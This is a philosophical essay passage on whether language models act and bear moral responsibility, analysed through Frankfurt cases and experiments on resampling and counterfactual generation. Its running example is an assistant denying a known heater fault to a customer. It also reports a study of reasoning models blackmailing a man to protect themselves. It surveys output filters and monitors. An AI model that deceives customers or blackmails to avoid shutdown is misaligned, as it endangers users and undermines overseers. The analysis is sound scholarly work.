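Semler thinks that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, but that existing ones cannot act intentionally because they lack mental states. Semler distinguishes two grades of moral agency. To be capable of doing wrong, a system must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts. To be responsible for the wrong, it must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Semler interprets the usual requirement of control as responsiveness to reasons, so a lack of alternatives does not disqualify the models. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) argues that neither action nor responsiveness to moral reasons requires consciousness, so a lack of consciousness does not disqualify them either. Keshet, who requires states that mean something to the system itself, would probably find this view too generous.

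Semler considers two accounts of mental states. On the first, they are internal representations of the world, and Semler finds the evidence for these in language models too patchy. On the second, which is closer to List's approach, Semler's test is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system makes its behaviour easier to explain and predict. Semler doesn't think it is enough that such an explanation is possible, since we can say that a volcano erupts because it wants to. But requiring that no other explanation exists would be too strict, since in principle we could explain people by their genes and neurons.

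The chatbots in Semler's evidence did badly by this standard. In twenty questions, a person picks an object at the start. A chatbot claimed to have picked one, but named a different object each time the researchers had it generate the final answer again. Small changes of wording also changed models' answers, and users could talk them out of their apparent convictions. In another experiment, models put words into alphabetical order better than into reverse alphabetical order, which is much rarer in their training text. Their training explains that gap better than any belief does.

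These results come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about current ones. A model that writes out its reasoning could name an object there and stick to it. The standard is still usable and is easy to apply to the fault question. If the assistant denies the fault when a customer asks about "known faults" but admits it when asked whether "anything is wrong with" the heater, an aim of hiding the fault explains very little of its behavior. If it denies the fault under every wording and also steers customers away from the page that lists it, that aim explains a good deal.

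### Does acting require alternatives?

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, holds that nothing could act if determinism were true. On this view, to act is to exercise a two-way power, to do something or not to do it, and so to settle at that moment what one's body will do. If earlier events had already settled it, the agent would contribute nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of alternate possibilities follows immediately, without any appeal to fairness, because if all actions require alternatives, so do the actions we blame people for.

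Under greedy decoding, the weights, the prompt and the decoding rule determine the "No" before the assistant writes anything, so by Steward's standard it does not act. With sampling, it still would not act, because a random number would determine the answer. Steward also thinks that changes in a computer's parts fully explain what it does, leaving nothing for the computer as a whole to contribute, and doubts that anything except an animal could be an agent.

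Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, uses a similar idea against Frankfurt. If an earthquake shakes Jim's limbs through the movements of a samba, Jim has not danced. Likewise, if Black takes over Jones's nerves, he causes brain events and bodily movements in Jones, but he does not cause Jones to decide or to act. If Black threatens Jones instead, Jones does act, but he could have refused, though the consequences would have been terrible. Alvarez concludes that Black cannot make Jones perform an action that Jones is unable to avoid. So when Jones acts on his own, he does have the alternative of not performing that action.

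Alvarez also uses Frankfurt's later work against him. Frankfurt wrote in 1978 that a person's movements count as an action only if the person is guiding them and could step in to correct them. He contrasted a spider walking with a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. If Black controlled Jones completely, Jones would be like the spider on strings.

Fischer could reply that Black might give Jones new desires and beliefs, which would then lead Jones to act in the ordinary way. Steward answers that this assumes a theory she rejects, on which an action is just a movement caused by the right mental states. Her answer is fair, but it won't persuade anyone who accepts that theory. Fischer also thinks that alternatives this slight cannot be what makes Jones blameworthy. Steward agrees that they do not ground blame directly, but says they matter because without them there would be no agent to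 blame.

The obvious counterexample is an addict who takes a drug because of an irresistible urge but certainly seems to be doing something. Alvarez denies that such urges are literally irresistible. She argues that an addict can refuse any particular dose, and that quitting is so hard because it is difficult to stay motivated. Steward concedes that the addict may be unable to avoid injecting before long, just as a parent may be unable to stay out of a burning house with their children inside. But the addict can use either arm, and the parent can go in by the front door or the back. For Steward, an action needs only some description under which the agent could have done otherwise. A greedily decoded assistant fails to meet even this weak condition, because the decoding rule fixes every word of its denial. Still, it is hard to believe that the addict would no longer be acting if something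 in his brain also determined which arm he used.

Alvarez holds that acting requires the ability to refrain, but she takes no position on whether determinism removes that ability. Her argument therefore does not by itself show that a deterministic system never acts. List could accept her view of action and still say that the assistant acts.

Steward's argument depends on the claim that determinism rules out action, which Clarke challenges in *Agency and Incompatibilism*. Suppose Clarke reads about the Kennedy assassination and makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. Because his mind was not made up before, he settles what he believes at that moment, in an ordinary sense of "settle", even if earlier events made this inevitable. Steward would have to show that our concept of action involves a stronger kind of settling that determinism excludes.

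Steward also admits that if physicists proved determinism beyond doubt, she would withdraw her claim about agency rather than say that nobody has ever done anything. Engineers already have comparable proof that an assistant is deterministic when it uses greedy decoding on controlled software. Steward can reasonably reply that we are sure that people act but not that the assistant does. That reply then depends on whether the assistant has anything like a mind to make up.

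### Which premises evidence could touch

Whether responsibility requires commitment and whether acting requires a two-way power are questions about our concepts, so no experiment on a language model could answer them. Steward cites psychological research on how infants and adults think about agents, but that research shows how we classify things, not whether we classify them correctly. Whether a given system is deterministic, however, is an empirical question, which an engineer can usually settle.

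Researchers can partly test Keshet's fourth premise. They can look for internal states that track the heater's condition and not just the wording of the records. They can also test for something like commitment. An engineer could ask the assistant, early in a long conversation, to adopt a policy of reporting every known fault, and later give it an incentive to conceal one. If the assistant kept to the policy, or broke it and corrected itself unprompted, that would be evidence against Keshet's claim that models do not treat anything they have written as binding. He could answer that the policy still meant nothing *to* the assistant, but then he would have to say what evidence, if any, would change his mind.

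## What experiments on language models show about their alternatives

Engineers can come very close to taking a language model back to the moment before a decision and letting it decide again, which nobody can do with Jones. They can restore the weights, the prompt and everything the model had written up to some point, and run the program from there. If they also restore the state of the random number generator, they get the same answer, as *The Token Not Taken* explains. So an experiment that produces a different answer must have changed something, and its bearing on the claim that the model "could have answered otherwise" depends on what it changed.

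| What the experimenter changes | What stays the same | The sense of "could" it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw | Weights and prompt | What is possible given this model and this question |
| A token or sentence of the reply | Weights, prompt and earlier text | What the model would have answered if it had written something else first |
| The prompt | Weights, and the random draw if someone recorded it | What the model can do in similar cases |
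| Internal activity during the reply | Weights and prompt | What is possible given a slightly different inner state |

An experimenter can easily change more than one of these by accident. If the heater company has updated its product records since the customer's conversation, the prompt has changed, and we can learn little about the old draw from a new answer.

### Branching a reply at each token

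Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that decide a whole answer. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reason through a question and answer it. At each token in the reply, they took up to ten alternatives that the model had given a probability of at least 5 per cent, substituted each one for the original, and had the model finish the reply 30 times from each. A second model extracted the final answers. This gave a distribution of final answers for every position, and a statistical test identified the positions where the distribution changed suddenly. Analysing each reply took about a million tokens, so the team used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

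In one question, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The 34th token was "Mia", and from then on almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Putting "Robin" in that position produced a completely different set of answers. An engineer who looked only at the end of the reply would have found the model nearly certain and might have concluded that it never had an alternative.

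Sudden changes of this kind appeared in 63 per cent of replies on a task about joining letters, 43 per cent on a broad knowledge test, and 27 to 32 per cent on three other reasoning tasks. They appeared in 7 per cent of short stories and in none of the replies about coin flips. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of reaching the end of a reply without drawing a token that would have shifted the answers substantially. This chance averaged 13 to 33 per cent, depending on the task.

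Some of the deciding tokens were trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model opened a bracket after the word "consumption". This counts against treating such forks as choices. Kane's businesswoman is torn between two things she has reason to do, but a reason to open a bracket would not also be a reason to give a different sum. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that newer models' reasoning and accuracy on the same question can similarly change a great deal depending on whether the text begins with "Let" or "To".

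Bigelow and colleagues compare a language model with a person telling a story about a man who wakes up in a hotel. If she says "hole" by mistake, she will probably correct herself, whereas the model might carry on with a story about a hole. By Frankfurt's test of whether an agent could step in and correct its own movements, a model that never corrects its slips does little that counts as action. But GPT-3.5, the model they studied, was not trained to write long reasoning and revise it, as later models are.

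Forks matter more when a model acts as well as writes text. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), changing one token altered a later action after roughly 2 tokens in a simulated web shop, 12 to 18 in a simulated household and 30 in a search task. If an assistant can look up records, a word it has just written might therefore keep it from ever opening the page with the fault on it.

### Resampling the reasoning

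In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They used a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, and one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times, and compared the final answers it reached when the sentence was kept with those it reached when the sentence was replaced by one with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation.

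An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, suggests instead that the calculations matter most. But the plan has often already determined which calculations the model does. Similarly, if the heater assistant reasons before it answers and writes early on that it will reassure the customer, the "No" may be almost inevitable by the time it comes, even if the model could easily have sampled a different plan. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how settled an answer is by the share of continuations that still reach it, and finds that models sometimes settle on a wrong answer very early.

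These studies do not show how common alternatives are. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, so they knew in advance that it could reach more than one answer. On a question that the model always gets right, resampling might find no point where its reasoning could have led to a different answer.

Resampling can also test the old compatibilist claim that an agent could have done otherwise if it would have done otherwise had it chosen to. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models threaten to reveal a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or the like. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other contexts changed the outcome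 very little on average. The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences and kept one with the intended meaning. Sentences chosen this way had a much larger effect, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail completely.

So "it would have refrained if it had had doubts" is true of some of these models, at least for doubts they might have had at that point. This partly answers the objection about the man in a coma, who would walk if he chose to but cannot choose to. The model produced the doubt itself on another draw, so the researchers did not have to insert it. This answer works only for sampling, because under greedy decoding the model would have written the same next sentence every time.

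Macar and colleagues also found that a stated motive may have little effect on what a model does. Some of the reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Models often repeat an idea after someone deletes it, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer appeared anywhere in the text. Removing these sentences left the rate of blackmail about the same, while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Frankfurt's followers need this kind of evidence because they judge an agent by what actually led to the act. If the heater assistant's reasoning included the thought that a filter would block any admission, an engineer could remove that thought and see whether the denial became less common.

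Other influences are spread across the reasoning rather than concentrated at a single fork. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They collected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the professor, then removed the hint and gave the model longer and longer portions of that reasoning. The model usually became gradually more likely to give the wrong answer, as many slightly biased steps added up.

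### Keeping the noise and changing the prompt

Resampling shows what might have happened on another draw. A customer could also ask what the assistant would have said, with the same luck, if the question or the records had been different. Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, answer this by separating the luck from the rest of the computation:

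1. The model computes a score $s_v$ for every token $v$, as usual.
2. The software draws a separate random number $u_v$ for each token from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution.
3. It adds the two and takes the token with the highest total, $\arg\max_v\,(s_v/T + u_v)$, where $T$ is the temperature. This picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would.
4. It keeps the random numbers, or the generator's state, which is enough to recreate them.
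5. Someone changes the prompt or an earlier token. The model computes new scores, and the software adds the *old* random numbers and again takes the highest total.

Suppose the heater assistant runs at temperature 1 and the random numbers for the first token are 0.3 for "No", 0.8 for "Yes" and −0.2 for "I". The table adds these numbers to the scores from the fault question and from the two altered prompts used earlier to test whether the model responds to reasons. The score for "I" stays at 0 before its random number is added.

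| | "No" | "Yes" | "I" | Reply begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | "No" |
| Customer types in capitals | 1.9 + 0.3 = 2.2 | 1.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 | 0.0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | "No" |
| Fault can leak carbon monoxide | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 2.3 + 0.8 = 3.1 | 0.0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | "Yes" |

With these random numbers, the assistant would have admitted the fault if the records had mentioned carbon monoxide, but capital letters would have made no difference. If the random number for "Yes" had been 1.2, the reply to the original question would still have begun with "No", with 2.3 for "No" and 2.2 for "Yes". Capital letters would then have changed the reply to "Yes", with 2.3 for "Yes" and 2.2 for "No".

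Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on two open models with 2,000 questions from real users. They replaced one token in each reply and had the model rewrite what followed. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the old random numbers than when they drew fresh ones. In one test, a model had written a story about Captain Lyra, who finds an island of treasure and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and kept the random numbers. The model's next sentence was the same as before, but the one after it differed partway through, and the story then turned to Maeve's lost love, who comes back to her. Since the random numbers were the same, the name must have made the difference. The comparison is less informative for a long text, because once the two versions no longer line up word for word, each old random number falls on a different part of the story.

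Usually nobody has recorded the random numbers used to generate a text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers from the finished text what they could have been. If we know only that the assistant began with "No", we can average over every set of numbers that fits. The chance that it would also have begun with "No" is then 94 per cent for the customer who types in capitals and 35 per cent for the gas leak.

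### Beckers's simpler method

Beckers argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that most of this machinery is unnecessary. We can find out what a model might have said to a different prompt by giving it that prompt repeatedly. This works for commercial models whose sampler outsiders cannot see or alter. The assistant would begin its reply with "No" about 63 per cent of the time if given the question in capitals, and about 23 per cent of the time if given the gas leak prompt.

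Both figures are lower than those obtained by inferring the noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that inferring the noise always makes the token that actually appeared more likely. Beckers regards this as a bias that suits some purposes and not others. For example, if a model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers to either of two prompts, the requirement behind the fixed-noise method implies that it would certainly have given the same answer to the other prompt. On Beckers's method, all 1,000 answers remain equally likely.

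A more serious objection is that sampling can be written as a fixed function plus noise in many ways, which produce the same probabilities but can disagree about what would have happened. A common sampler, for example, draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes down a list of tokens, adding up their probabilities until the total passes that number. Suppose the number in this run is 0.64. Whether the run would have told the truth if the question had been in capitals then depends on the order of the list. If "No" comes first, it covers everything up to 0.67 for the original question but only up to 0.63 for the question in capitals, so the capitals would have changed the answer to "Yes". If the list runs the other way, "No" covers everything above 0.33 for the original and above 0.37 for the capitals, so the answer would have stayed "No".

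Beckers therefore treats the draw as random and ignores how the software produces it. That seems better for questions about blame, since nobody would excuse or condemn the assistant because of the order of its vocabulary. The fixed-noise method is still useful to an engineer who wants to compare two prompts without chance affecting the comparison.

Neither method can show the customer whether the assistant could have answered the *same* question truthfully. If the prompt does not change, both the fixed-noise method and Beckers's return the answer the assistant gave, because both count what actually happened as what would have happened. Only a fresh random draw could give a different answer to the same prompt, and the model makes no random draws at temperature zero.

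### What can change at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no random noise, so there is none to hold fixed when the prompt changes. The output is a function of the prompt, and Beckers notes that, in that case, everyone agrees that running the model on another prompt shows what it would have said. Getting a different answer to the same prompt requires changing the weights, the internal activity or the details of the arithmetic.

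A very small change can alter a model's reply if the top two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero with different batch sizes and different numbers and types of processor. At one point in a reply, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so the reply continued differently. One reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared when the team did the arithmetic with more digits.

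Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two scores must be for batching to change the top token. They ran a small model on texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a coarser number format that many companies use, the disturbances from batching were eight times as large, but 99.9 per cent of them changed the gap between the top two scores by no more than 0.375. The assistant's "No" leads by a full point.

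But a long reply has many chances for a tie. If every token had a 62 in 32,640 chance of changing, independently of the others, about 85 per cent of 1,000-token replies would contain at least one change. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), three models each carried out 60 pairs of identical tasks at temperature zero, using tools. The two runs had the same number of steps and tokens in only 46, 32 and 31 of those pairs. So an assistant that reasons at length before it answers the fault question might reason differently each time, even if no other answer ever comes close in probability to its final "No".

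Near-ties are an easy case for List. A rounding difference in the last digit is surely too small to count as a difference in goals, wherever he draws that line. If such a difference would have changed the assistant's answer from "No" to "Yes", then "Yes" was compatible with everything the assistant wanted and believed. "Yes" was therefore an agential possibility in List's sense, although the assistant had no more control over the rounding than over a random draw.

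Researchers can also deliberately change a model's internal activity. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes an internal pattern that makes one small open model favour common words. Weakening this pattern moved a token from second or third place to the top. On three arithmetic problems, the model then took account of a quantity it had left out and reached the right answer. The paper concludes that the change gave the model no new capability. Vihvelin or Fara could call this a masked ability. But an outsider had to intervene to bring it out, as with the serum that would have cured Ann's kleptomania.

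In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to push a small Llama model towards a chosen answer by adding to its internal activity as it wrote. In one problem about the sale of a book, this worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never afterwards. The team also trained a simple program to predict, from the model's internal activity partway through a reply, how often new continuations from that point would reach each answer. Its error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a similar program that used a different model's activity on the same text. So the model's state seems to carry some information about where its reply might go that is not obvious from the words. The evidence comes from ten questions, and it does not show that the model considers these answers as options, since the wobble of a spinning coin also carries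 information about how it will land.

### Why a probability is not an ability

In most of these experiments, something other than the model causes it to switch to a different output. Bigelow's team inserted "Robin", and the doubts that stopped the blackmail came from a random number generator. If "Yes" has a probability of 24 per cent, random sampling would produce it 24 per cent of the time, but that doesn't show whether the model can answer "Yes" when it should.

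Comparing probabilities across prompts is more informative. At temperature 1, the assistant's chance of beginning with "Yes" is 24 per cent for the original question, 28 per cent when the customer types in capitals and 70 per cent when the fault could leak carbon monoxide. If the chance had stayed at 24 per cent however dangerous the fault was, any "Yes" would have been an accident. The increase suggests that something in the model makes honesty more likely when it matters more. This responsiveness is closer to an ability, and Fischer and Ravizza require it for moral responsibility, although they do not count it as an alternative.

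A strict incompatibilist can accept all of these results. Under greedy decoding, each different answer came from a different prompt, different weights, different activity or different arithmetic, and the consequence argument holds all of those fixed. With sampling, it also holds the seed fixed. If an operator replaced the seed with a physical source of true randomness, even the complete state of the machine would not determine the answer. But Kane would still say that the draw was not the model's doing, and further sampling could not refute him.

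## Whether output filters create real Frankfurt cases

Critics of Frankfurt often object that his cases are too strange to tell us much about ordinary blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an amended principle that applies only in ordinary circumstances, where nobody has a neurosurgeon's device in his head. Frankfurt's defenders reply with more ordinary cases, such as a car with dual controls. Sally steers to the right, and her instructor doesn't touch his controls. He would have turned the car to the right if she had shown any sign of going elsewhere. Output filters look like another everyday example, since companies routinely put them around language models, but whether they are one depends on what the filter would have done if the model had written something else.

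### What the software would have done

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual ways of detecting a disallowed answer. A program can look for banned phrases, a classifier can learn to recognise harmful text, or a second model can judge what the first one wrote. When a model uses tools or runs code, a monitor can also inspect each action and stop it. What happens after detection matters more to Frankfurt's argument than the method of detection.

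The simplest option is to block the reply, so the customer gets an error message or nothing. The heater company's filter instead replaces an admission with the company's own denial. Other systems discard the draft and have the model write another, sometimes telling it what was wrong, until a draft passes or the system stops retrying.

Software can also act before there is any text to check. After the model has scored every token, a program can set the scores of disallowed tokens to minus infinity. Softmax then gives them a probability of zero, and greedy decoding does not select them. Programmers mostly use this technique for routine tasks such as making a model produce correctly formatted data. Software can also monitor the model's internal activity for a pattern that tends to precede a disallowed answer and, when the pattern becomes strong enough, change the activity to steer the model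 away from that answer.

Suppose the assistant had been heading towards an admission of the fault:

| Safeguard | What the software would have done | Could the model still write the truth? | What the customer would have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Withheld the finished reply | Yes, in full | Silence or an error message |
| Replacement | Swapped in the company's denial | Yes, in full | The same denial |
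| Retry | Discarded the draft and asked for another | Yes, in a draft that nobody sees | Whichever later draft passed |
| Token removal | Struck out disallowed tokens before each pick | Not in the reply | Something made of permitted tokens |
| Internal change | Altered the model's activity when a monitor fired | Only if the monitor fired too late | Probably a denial, if the change worked |

### Locke's locked room

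John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily, although he is not free to leave. If the man is also responsible for staying, Locke had a counterexample to the principle of alternate possibilities 280 years before Frankfurt did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the man both stays in the room and decides to stay. Because the door is locked, he could not have avoided staying, but it is far from clear that we should blame him for that. We might blame him for deciding to stay, if he had promised to be somewhere else, but he could have decided to leave and banged on the door. So nothing he does is both unavoidable and blameworthy.

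A filter that acts on finished text is like the lock. It ensures that the customer will not learn the truth from the assistant, but it doesn't affect what the assistant writes, whereas Black would control the decision itself. If the software samples at temperature 1, about 24 drafts in 100 will still begin with "Yes", and the company's logs could show each of those admissions in full. So an operator who says that the filter left the model no alternative is wrong about writing the denial, which is the act we might blame the model for. Greedy decoding may have removed the alternative to writing it.

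Blocking and replacement affect the customer differently. If a plain block had stopped an admission, she would have received no reply. She might then have telephoned the shop, and at least she would not have believed something false. So an assistant behind a plain block could have spared her the lie, although it could not have told her the truth, while an assistant behind a replacement filter could have done neither.

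### Acts and consequences

Van Inwagen argued that some principles linking responsibility to alternatives survive Frankfurt's examples. *Reply to van Inwagen* quotes one, which holds that nobody is responsible for a fact unless they could at some time have done something to prevent it. Suppose Jones votes for the candidate Black favours. That candidate would have had the extra vote whatever Jones had decided, because Black would have ensured it. Jones might therefore be responsible for voting as he did, but not for the fact that the candidate has one more vote.

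With the replacement filter, the customer would have read a denial whatever the model wrote. On van Inwagen's principle, the model is therefore not responsible for the fact that she read a denial, though it may still be responsible for writing one. With a filter that only blocks outputs, she read a denial only because the model wrote it, so the model could be responsible for both.

Much depends on how we describe the consequence. "The customer reads a denial" is true whether the model or the filter writes the words. But the arrival of the model's denial is a particular event that arguably would not have happened if the filter had written the words, even if the wording had been identical. If we can hold someone responsible for a particular event of this kind, Frankfurt's argument may work for consequences as well as for acts.

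The philosopher William Rowe offered a counterexample that does not depend on this distinction. In his example, you are on a train heading for a safe stopping place. You throw a switch that sends it down another track, where it kills a dog tied there. Peter was ready to throw the switch if you did not, but you did not know this. Rowe holds you responsible for the dog's death, although you could not have prevented it.

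The filter is more like Peter than like the repaired track in Sartorio's runaway train case. That case seemed to support the opposite verdict because both tracks led to the victim and the agent who flipped the switch was not responsible for the death. But Sartorio's train was already heading for the victim and would have reached him if nobody had done anything more, whereas nothing was going to mislead the customer until the model or the filter produced a false sentence. So if Rowe is right about the dog, the assistant could be responsible for the customer's false belief as well as for the denial. The company is in Peter's position, except that it also gave the model control of the switch.

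### Retrying until a draft passes

Suppose the software rejects every draft that begins with "Yes" and has the model try again at temperature 1. Of the drafts that pass, 88 per cent would begin with "No" and 12 per cent with "I". Five rejections in a row would happen in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Under this arrangement, any denial the customer reads is the model's own work. If the software gives no reason for rejecting a draft, the next draft is another random draw, made under no pressure. If the software adds a note that the reply must not mention faults, a model that then writes a denial has given in, much as the reasonable Jones would have given in to a threat. Frankfurt allowed Black to use threats, so the version with the note is closer to his case. Even so, a model that has had a draft rejected has already written an admission, so it did tell the truth and wasn't merely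 able to.

Under greedy decoding, retrying would produce the same admission each time unless the software changed the prompt. The filter would keep rejecting it, and the customer would end up with no reply.

### Removing tokens before the choice

Token removal comes closest to Frankfurt's design, because it can prevent the admission from being written. Removing only "Yes" would not be enough, since an admission can begin in other ways. So suppose the operator permits exactly one reply to the fault question, "No, this heater has no known faults", and the software removes every token that would not continue that sentence, so the assistant cannot write anything else. Suppose also that the assistant uses greedy decoding and would have written the same sentence without the software. Then the highest-scoring token at each step was already permitted, and the software removed only tokens that would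 not have been chosen anyway.

Philosophers call similar cases blockage cases. David Hunt imagines that something has closed off every neural pathway to a different decision, while the process that leads to Jones's actual decision runs without interference. In a case by Alfred Mele and David Robb, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it on his own at that moment. Neither case needs a prior sign, so both avoid the dispute about whether such a sign would already have determined what Jones did. Token removal does not need one either, because the software uses a list of permitted tokens and predicts nothing.

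The usual objection to blockage is that a decision with every alternative blocked hardly differs from one determined by the brain's structure. In a language model, we can at least separate what the model contributed from what the software contributed. The program could be written in two ways. One version removes the disallowed tokens and then takes the highest-scoring token that remains. The other takes the highest-scoring token, checks it, and removes tokens only if the check fails. Under greedy decoding, both versions produce the same text from every prompt. In the fault question, the first removes tokens at every step, while the second never removes any and so, like Black, never intervenes. It is hard to believe that blame could depend on which version the programmer chose. If it doesn't, an intervention that runs but makes no difference should count the same as one that never runs.

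That helps Frankfurt's followers, but it won't satisfy an incompatibilist, who can point out that greedy decoding had determined the answer before the software removed anything.

With sampling, the removal can change the answer even when the model produces a permitted word. Suppose the software removes only "Yes" as a possible first token, which raises the probability of "No" from 67 to 88 per cent. If the operator has kept the random numbers, an engineer can use the method of Chatzi and colleagues to find out which denials would have occurred anyway. About three-quarters would have. In the other quarter, the model would have produced "Yes" without the removal. In those cases the software intervened, as Black never does, although the customer could not tell.

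### Flickers of freedom

Many defenders of the principle reply that some small alternative, which Fischer calls a flicker of freedom, always remains in a Frankfurt case. One version is that Jones could at least have shown an inclination to decide differently, which is what Black was watching for. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this doesn't help, because an inclination is hardly an action and comes before the decision we blame him for. A more promising version, which Capes relies on, is that Jones could have avoided deciding as he did *on his own*. The encyclopedia illustrates this version with a 1984 paper by Naylor.

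Fischer demands that an alternative be robust enough to explain why the person is responsible. Under McKenna's more detailed standard, the alternative must be within the person's control, less bad than what they did, and something it would have been reasonable for them to consider. For example, Kurt could have sat down and whistled a tune instead of stealing John's lunch, but if that was so remote from his circumstances that he never thought of it, it does not help explain why he is to blame for the theft.

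If a filter blocks or replaces text only after the assistant has written it, the option of writing the truth is much more than a flicker of freedom. Writing the truth is less bad than lying, and the assistant had ample reason to consider it, given what was in the records. The only doubt is whether the assistant controls which it writes, and that doubt applies to any language model, with or without a filter. These filters therefore pose little threat to the principle of alternate possibilities.

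Token removal leaves the assistant far fewer alternatives when only one reply is permitted. The text so far determines the scores, and the software can pick only one token. If the assistant samples some reasoning first, a different draw during that reasoning might have led it to conclude that it should tell the customer about the fault. Reaching that conclusion would be like the prisoner's decision to leave, an alternative worth having even though the door is locked. But an operator could restrict the reasoning too, or use a monitor that changes the model's internal activity before the reasoning reaches that conclusion. The only remaining alternative would then be a pattern of activity just strong enough to set off the monitor, which is no better than the mere inclination judged unhelpful in the encyclopedia.

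Some defenders answer Fischer that a flicker does not have to be robust, because it matters only as a sign that nothing determined what the person did. With sampled reasoning, a flicker would be such a sign, though the undetermined event would be a random draw. If the software uses greedy decoding throughout, there is no flicker even of this kind.

### Whether the filter is part of the agent

The discussion so far treats the filter as an outsider, but the customer deals with a single assistant and reads only its final output. No outsider intervenes when a person drafts a furious email, rereads it and deletes it. If the filter is the assistant's equivalent of rereading, then the case has no counterpart to Black, only an agent that could not have told the customer the truth.

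Where we draw the line matters most to compatibilists like Michael Smith, who think Jones keeps the ability to do otherwise because it is a disposition. In *Finking Frankfurt*, Cohen and Handfield (2007) grant that this works for some cases. In their example, Laertes stabs Hamlet of his own accord, while Claudius is ready to activate a device that would force Laertes to do it. Laertes may still be able to refrain, just as a glass is still fragile if a sorcerer stands ready to toughen it the moment anything strikes it. But Cohen and Handfield think the glass is not fragile if it is made of a material that would toughen itself when struck. Their test, taken from Sungho Choi, is whether an exact copy of the thing would obviously have the disposition.

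Frankfurt's willing addict is like the self-toughening glass. She takes a drug because she wants it, but her craving would have made her take it anyway. An exact copy of her would have the same addiction, so on the dispositional account she cannot refrain. Yet she seems as responsible as Laertes. Cohen and Handfield argue that her responsibility does not depend on her having chosen to start taking the drug, since we would judge her the same way if she had been addicted from birth. Anyone who says she can refrain must also say so of an addict who hates his addiction and fights it in vain. Hsiao defends Smith, arguing that this criticism is inconclusive because it rests on a debatable assumption. Kaiserman credits Cohen and Handfield with the idea behind his own case of latent kleptomania.

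With software, anyone can carry out the copying test. If an engineer copies the weights to another machine, a separate filter stays behind, and nothing stops the copy from telling a customer about the fault. But suppose the operator had trained the back-up into the weights, so that any move towards an admission would trigger a stronger tendency to deny. The copy would then have the same back-up. The same would be true if the engineer copied the whole service, including a separate filter. So a defender who ties responsibility to this kind of ability may have to blame the assistant when the back-up is in a separate program and excuse it when the back-up is in the weights, although the back-up did nothing in either case.

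Frankfurt's followers can avoid this result because they ask only what produced the denial. But they need to know that the back-up did not contribute, which is harder to establish inside a neural network, where a trained tendency is not a separate component that can be switched off. An engineer would have to weaken the tendency and see whether the scores for "No" and "Yes" changed.

Suppose a developer sells one model as two products, only one of which has safeguards for cybersecurity requests. If the heater company switched from one product to the other, the same model would still answer its customers, and the difference in safeguards would be irrelevant to heaters. It would be odd to say that a new agent had taken over and that yesterday's lie was somebody else's. For a cybersecurity request, though, the two products might behave so differently that a user would naturally take them for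 two assistants. If both gave the same answer to such a request, and the safeguards had no effect, the case would be very close to Jones with and without Black.

The best candidate for blame therefore seems to be the model when its own text reaches the customer, and whoever wrote the replacement when it does not. The filter itself is a poor candidate. *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention* argues that the classic examples fail because they present the intervener as an agent but give it no agency. Even if this objection works against Black, it is weak against examples that use a filter, because nobody needs to regard a filter as an agent.

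### Levy's swimmer and Cova's reply

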